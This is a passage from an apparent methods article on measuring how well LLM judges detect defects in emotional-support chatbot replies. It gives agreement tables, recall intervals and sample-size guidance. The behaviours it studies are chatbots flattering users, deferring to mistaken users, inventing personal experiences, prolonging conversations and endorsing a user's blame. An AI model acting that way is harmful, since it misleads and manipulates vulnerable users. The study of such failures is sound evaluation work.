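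Telling similar chatbots apart is harder. GPT-4o rated Emotional-Llama, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for emotional support, 0.34 points higher for empathy than the original model on single replies and 0.42 points higher on whole dialogues. The researchers take this as evidence that the training made it more empathetic. When they repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5, the differences were 0.02 and -0.07, respectively. Although the correlation across all the dialogues was respectable, GPT-4o's scores weren't precise enough to support a claim about two similar models.

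Combining different defects in one figure can hide a weakness too, as Huang, Zhu and colleagues found in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). Their test covers chatbot behaviour that may encourage unhealthy attachment. In a first check of 90 replies, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% between annotators. The researchers then took 20 new replies for each of nine behaviours, including these four:

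| Behaviour | Between annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal experiences | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Deferring to a mistaken user | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Trying to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |

All three judges, each released in 2026, were good at spotting invented experiences but much worse than people at deciding when praise was excessive. Twenty replies are enough to reveal a possible weakness but not to measure it, since agreement on 14 of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. Percentage agreement also doesn't show whether the judges missed flattery or saw it where there was none, and these errors need opposite corrections.

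### Endorsement that untrained readers miss

Chi and colleagues separated the two errors, but only for their untrained raters. The potentially harmful pattern in their study is endorsement, which covers three behaviours: presenting a guess about someone's motives as fact (such as "They clearly don't respect you"), agreeing with the user about who is to blame, and raising the emotional intensity. The table compares the majority vote of about three untrained raters with the labels on which both clinically trained annotators agreed.

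| Behaviour | Present, and untrained raters found it | Absent, and untrained raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another view | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 86% |

The untrained raters reported comfort very often, including in 41% of the cases where both experts found none. They rarely reported endorsement when it was absent, but missed it in 12 of the 30 cases where it was present. They also agreed very little on how strong the endorsement was (ICC = 0.08).

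Both LLM judges graded endorsement more like the experts than the untrained raters did. The judges' weighted kappas with the experts' average were above 0.6, compared with 0.41 for the untrained raters' average. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, because the judges received a detailed scoring guide and the untrained raters received a simplified one. The kappas don't show how many of the 30 cases the judges would have caught.

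Chi and colleagues give a 95% interval of 42% to 75% for the 60% figure, but the true interval is probably wider, because some of the 30 cases may come from the same reply and so not be independent. The figure also combines all three behaviours, so it doesn't show which one the raters missed most. And these were the clearer cases, since both experts had marked them even though they often disagreed about endorsement.

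If a judge found all 30 cases, a team using the crowdworkers' majority vote as the correct answers would count the 12 that the crowd missed as false alarms. The judge's measured precision would be at most 60%, and a judge that missed the same cases as the crowd would score higher.

### How many defects a check needs

The uncertainty in recall depends on how many true defects the sample contains, not on how many conversations people read. The Wilson interval, which Chi and colleagues used, suits small samples. If a judge catches a share $\hat{p}$ of *n* defects, the 95% interval is

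$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The table applies it to a judge that catches half the defects. The last column shows the average number of randomly chosen conversations people would have to label to find that many defects if 5% of conversations contained one.

| True defects | Judge catches | 95% interval for recall | Conversations to label |
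|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24–76% | 200 |
| 30 | 15 | 33–67% | 600 |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60% | 2,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 45–55% | 8,000 |

With 10 defects, the result is compatible with a recall (the share of defects the judge catches) anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Even if the judge caught all 10, its recall could be as low as 72%.

Most small checks include fewer than 10 defective dialogues. If 5% of dialogues are defective, a random sample of 12 would more likely than not contain no defective ones, a sample of 30 would contain none about one time in five, and a sample of 70 would contain three or four on average. Even MEDAL's deliberate search for defects found few conversations that both annotators marked as lacking empathy.

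Researchers can save some labelling by letting the judge sort the conversations first. Suppose it flags 80 of 2,000 conversations and people confirm 50 of those flags. People then label a random 200 of the 1,920 conversations that the judge passed and find 5 defects. That suggests the judge missed about 48 defects, so its recall is about 51%. This takes 280 labels instead of 2,000, but the interval for recall is wide, from about 31% to 71%, because the estimate of missed defects is based on only five cases. Labelling more of the passed conversations would narrow the interval. Checking only the flagged conversations would measure precision but not recall.

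A useful report gives, for each defect, the number of true cases, how the researchers chose the conversations, how well the annotators agreed, and the judge's recall and precision. For example, a team might report that it deliberately sampled 300 conversations, that 40 of them lacked empathy, and that kappa between the annotators was 0.55. If the judge flagged 36 conversations, 24 of them correctly, its recall would be 60% (95% interval 45–74%) and its precision 67% (50–80%). A developer could then adjust the precision for how often the defect occurs in real use. Teams that use rating scales would first need to decide which scores count as a failure, preferably before seeing the judge's results.
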